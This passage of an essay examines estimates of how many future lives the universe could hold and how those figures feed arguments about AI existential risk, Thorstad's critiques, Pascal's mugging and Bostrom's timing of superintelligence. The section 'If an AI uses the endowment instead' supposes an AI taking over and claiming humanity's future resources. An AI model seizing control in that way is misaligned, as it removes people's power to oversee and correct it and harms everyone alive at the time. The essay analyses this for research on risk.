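Ord's limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. He warns that they may not hold if the acceleration stops. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. The evidence was between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which supernova data the team included, short of the 5 sigma physicists usually want before claiming a discovery. Weaker dark energy would let probes go further, but the gain for Bostrom's total is limited because the whole observable universe has about 250 times as many stars as his count, and most of the extra ones would have burned out by the time anyone reached them.

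If several of the worst cases hold at once, the reachable universe could support about 10^38 lives. In this scenario, chips never improve on those of 2025, an emulation has to include the brain's chemistry, rivals leave us only 10^5 galaxies, and stars are as dim as they are in reality. The total is twenty orders of magnitude below the headline estimate but still larger than the 10^35 lives Bostrom gives for biological humans.

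### From capacity to expected number

All of these figures are capacities. Newberry estimates the number of lives in several possible futures, from staying on Earth to settling every reachable galaxy, and lets readers supply the probabilities needed to calculate an expected number.

For digital minds he starts from power instead of operations. He assumes that each mind needs 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, and that 1% of a star's output goes to running such minds. A star like the Sun then supports about 10^23 minds at once, and the reachable universe about 10^44. Over 10^10 centuries, this comes to 10^54 lives. Bostrom's emulations would use far less power, about 3 milliwatts each at 10^18 operations per second and the Landauer limit for room temperature.

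Newberry's headline figure for the expected number of lives is only 10^30, which is hard to reconcile with his own table. At a probability of 10^-24, the largest future alone would contribute:

10^54 lives × 10^-24 = 10^30 lives

Any probability above 10^-24 for the largest future, roughly the chance of tossing 80 heads in a row, would push the expected number past Newberry's headline figure of 10^30. That figure matches his estimate for digital minds confined to the Solar System, though he doesn't say that it comes from there. He says it would be unduly sceptical to consider travel between galaxies close to impossible, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of the largest future would make the expected number 10^45. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities.

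His example of a very sceptical reader has a similar problem. This reader gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to settling the Solar System and none to going further, and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital minds. Newberry's result is 10^28 lives. But his estimate for a settled Solar System is 10^27 biological lives, so the inputs give:

10^-4 × 10^27 lives = 10^23 lives

Digital minds barely change this. Newberry lets the reader assume that they use resources a billion times more efficiently than biological people, but with a trillionth of the resources they would add only a thousandth to the total. The printed 10^28 can't follow from these inputs, because it is larger than the total would be even if the Solar System were certain to be settled. He calculated it with an online model, so either the model or the printed list of inputs probably contains a mistake. The corrected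 10^23 is still about a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

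## What the numbers do in arguments about AI risk

Bostrom's figures are best known for their part in an argument that reducing the risk of human extinction does more expected good than almost any other use of money or effort. It has four premises:

1. The reachable universe could support a vast number of good lives.
2. Each additional good life makes the outcome better, and counts as much as any other.
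3. What we do now can change the probability that those lives will exist.
4. We should do whatever has the highest expected value, even if the change in probability is tiny.

Only the first premise concerns physics and computing. Someone could accept the estimate of 10^58 lives and still reject the conclusion by denying any of the other premises.

Bostrom did the multiplication in his 2013 paper. He began with the Earth-only future and a reduction in risk of a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8:

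10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

He then took the 10^52 lives that emulations could have, allowed only a 1% chance that this figure is right, and cut the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20:

10^52 lives × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

The paper gives the second result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. This understates Bostrom's conclusion by a factor of ten billion, though 10^20 is still more than ten billion times the number of people alive.

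### Which conclusions need the largest number

Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million. The expected number of lives it saves depends on whose lives we count.

| Lives at stake | Lives saved, in expectation |
|---|---|
| People now alive (8 billion) | 8,000 |
| Earth-only future (10^16) | 10^10 |
| Bostrom's 2014 total (10^58) | 10^52 |

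If the programme costs a billion dollars and we count only people now alive, it saves a life for about $125,000. If each person has 40 years left, that is roughly $3,000 per year of life. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, notes that many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. By that standard, the programme is very good value even if we give future generations no weight.

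If a catastrophe threatens only 8 billion lives, reducing the risk of it costs about $125,000 per life saved. Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets save a life from malaria for $5,000. To match that, the catastrophe would have to threaten about 200 billion lives. Bostrom's estimate for a future confined to Earth is 10^16 lives, 50,000 times as many, so reducing the risk can match bed nets even without counting digital minds or people in other galaxies.

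Much stronger claims depend on the largest number. Bostrom suggests one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. This holds for any reduction above 10^-7 on the Earth-only figure, and above 10^-49 on the 2014 figure. Nobody could ever tell whether an action had an effect as small as 10^-49.

### Whether extra lives count

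The total view treats creating a happy life as a gain of the same kind as saving one. Many philosophers disagree. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and it can't be worse for people who never exist. If one extra life adds nothing, neither do 10^58 of them, and Thorstad thinks this kind of objection may succeed even against astronomical numbers.

Bostrom considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If none of the six billion people then alive would live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He put that loss in the same range as world poverty and disease, which makes preventing extinction very important but not an overriding priority.

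However, Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of living people reaching that era below 1%, because people forecast technology so badly. Someone who did reach it might live for billions of subjective years. If those extra years kept their value, the stakes for people already alive would be astronomical too. A person-affecting utilitarian would then want advanced technology to arrive soon as well as safely, because anyone who died before it arrived would miss those extra years.

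Other reasons to prevent extinction don't involve adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us, and that if we are unsure what is valuable, we should preserve our ability to find out. These are good reasons, but a larger reachable universe doesn't make them stronger.

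### Whether the future would last

In his multiplications, Bostrom treats avoiding a catastrophe as securing the whole future. Thorstad objects that humanity could still go extinct in any later century. The Earth-only future lasts ten million centuries, and if the risk of extinction in each is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10^-8, the risk per century has to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). The estimates he cites for this century, mostly between 15 and 20%, are around a hundred thousand times higher.

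Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, calculates what it is worth to make only the present century safer. Suppose each century of human life has a value v and the risk stays at r. A civilization that survives this century can then expect value of v/r in total, counting this century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is:

fr × v/r = fv

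The level of risk doesn't change the value of reducing it, because when risk is high there is more to remove, but the future we save is likely to be short. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth no more than one century of human life. With a billion people on Earth and a risk of 20% per century, the expected number of future lives is about 4 billion instead of 10^16. The one-in-a-million reduction then saves about 4,000 future lives instead of ten billion.

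Thorstad makes a similar correction to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In the most favourable version of the original model, the cost was between 13 cents and $5 per year of life. If extinction risk from all sources is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If, in addition, the programme affects only this century's biological risk, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000.

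The results are very different if the present danger is temporary (the time of perils hypothesis). The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth in Thorstad's model, measured in centuries of human life at their present value. Risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and lower afterwards.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
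|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect a lasting fall in risk once humanity has mature technology. A disaster on one planet can't destroy many self-sustaining colonies, there would be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help foresee trouble. Distance protects settlers less from a hostile AI than from an asteroid, since the AI could follow them. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will reduce risk enough, but he leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, which is the most important case for AI risk.

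The blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply from December 2025. In the post's example, there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring extinction risk close to zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before then. Preventing a catastrophe is then a hundredth as valuable as it would be if survival now guaranteed a safe future. Dividing 10^52 lives by 100 still leaves 10^50.

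The arithmetic seems right, and it would be hard to defend a probability low enough to cancel the large numbers. But, as a commenter on the reply points out, the argument has changed. It now depends partly on the claim that safe AI could remove the other risks, which people who don't expect superintelligence have no reason to accept. Nearly all the expected value also comes from a scenario whose probability is a guess.

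Thorstad's other correction is that people may choose not to fill the space available. He cites a projection that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, well short of the 200 billion needed to match bed nets in the example above. He accepts that digital populations might expand much further if their designers made them want to. Bentham's Bulldog again replies that even a 1% chance of filling space lowers the expected population by only two orders of magnitude.

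### Very small probabilities

Multiplying a huge payoff by a tiny probability can lead to strange decisions, as Bostrom showed in a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the contents at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion (10^-16). The mugger offers a thousand quadrillion (10^18) happy days. The expected gain is about 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

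Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses a version of Pascal's mugging to object to the existential risk argument. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will save humanity from a plague, because the brewery also makes vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million. With 10^16 future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

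Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway, and puts the chance at 99%. That still leaves a tenth of a life. At the mugger's figure of 20,000 days per life, this is about 2,000 days, though he says 200. The mugger then warns that every choice carries some minute risk to humanity. Even driving to the shops could lead to a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If Pascal keeps maximizing expected value, such possibilities will dominate his life.

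Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a certain, modest one. One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but then people may neglect small contributions that add up. If a million people could each lower a risk by one in a trillion, they would together lower it by one in a million, but nobody would act if each ignored their own contribution. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that the alternatives are worse, because they require turning down trades that look attractive and letting the ranking of our options depend on remote events that we can't affect, including some in ancient Egypt.

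This dispute matters less for AI than the example of 10^-20 suggests. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Pascal's mugging*, compares working on such causes to voting. One vote rarely decides an election, but the chance isn't absurdly small, and the votes together decide the result. Bostrom's 2013 paper reports that typical estimates of total existential risk this century are 10 to 20%. Justifying a large effort against a risk of that size requires no special theory of tiny probabilities, unlike the claim about a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concedes in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems.

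### If an AI uses the endowment instead

If an asteroid killed everyone, the galaxies we could have settled would probably stay empty. An AI that took over, however, might settle them itself. The loss would then be the value of the future we would have created minus the value of the one the AI creates.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, so machines replacing us would not automatically count as an existential catastrophe. But if the machines had no conscious experience, even a rich and capable civilization would have nobody to enjoy it, and nearly everything of value would be lost. If they had happy lives, the loss might be much smaller. On the total view, an AI future with a tenth of the value of ours loses 90% of the potential, so the exponent in the estimate of the loss hardly changes. If the AI future had as many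 lives as ours and they were equally good, the only loss would be the harm the takeover did to people alive at the time.

The outcome could also be worse than an empty universe. Resources that can support 10^58 good lives can support about as many miserable ones, and if one life in a thousand were miserable, there would be 10^55 miserable lives. Bostrom mentioned in 2013 that some states may be far worse than death, but didn't pursue the point. If terrible futures are as likely as good ones and equally extreme, the expected value of survival is zero, however large the universe is.

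Attitudes to risk can change the conclusion people draw from these numbers. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* replaces expected value with a theory that lets people prefer a safe option to a gamble with a higher average. Someone who gives enough extra weight to the worst outcomes could prefer extinction to a future that might contain suffering on the scale Bostrom's estimates allow.

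William MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) concludes that improving the futures in which we survive may matter more than making survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilization would achieve on average 10% of the best possible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value from 8% of the maximum to 10%. Achieving the best future whenever we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Nobody knows how to do that, and it may be much easier to lower the risk of extinction by a percentage point than to raise the quality of a distant civilization. But work on what values AI systems have, and on who controls them, could both lower the risk of extinction and improve the future if we survive.

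### Speed against safety

In 2003 Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth delaying space colonization by more than 10 million years. The reduction adds 1% of the future's value in expectation. If a civilization can use the stars for at least a billion years, it loses no more than 1% of that time by starting 10 million years late.

This is an exchange rate, not a recommendation to wait. With an extinction risk of 20% per century from other sources, almost no civilization would survive a pause of even a few thousand years. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the dangers that build up while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

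Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the interests of people already alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

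(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The acceptable risk is much lower if waiting would improve safety. In his simplest timing model, if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, or about nine years if it starts at 50%. Another year's work would cut the risk from 19% to 17%, but for people alive now, the deaths during that year would outweigh the extra safety. By the 2003 calculation, the same two-point reduction would justify waiting more than 20 million years, if humanity could survive that long.

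The two papers reach such different conclusions because their calculations include different people. The 2026 calculation leaves out future generations and digital minds, so it does not use the 10^58 figure. More detailed versions account for people caring less about distant years, and for safety research progressing faster once researchers can study the finished system. In these versions, the best course is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could make things worse.

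In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the forum version, he says he set aside a companion analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, which "might never get done". A commenter under the paper, apparently Bostrom, says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct and treats it as one part of a more complex ethics. That is reasonable, but anyone who gives future lives substantial weight can't use the paper's 97% figure as a guide to acceptable risk.

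### The criticism from Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to the way of thinking behind these arguments. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence comes from a family of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They say AI developers use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability, while their systems harm marginalized people and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test such systems.

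A defender can reply that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, and that an AI catastrophe would kill marginalized people along with everyone else. The case for preventing one doesn't depend on longtermism, as the example of the 8,000 lives shows. Bostrom also warned in 2013 that people could exploit speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and he called reducing existential risk a rule of thumb for doing good that has exceptions.

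The largest numbers make abuse easier. On the 2014 figure, a policy that kills a million people saves more lives than it takes, in expectation, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one part in 10^52. No evidence could show whether a policy has an effect that small, so anyone could claim one for almost any policy.
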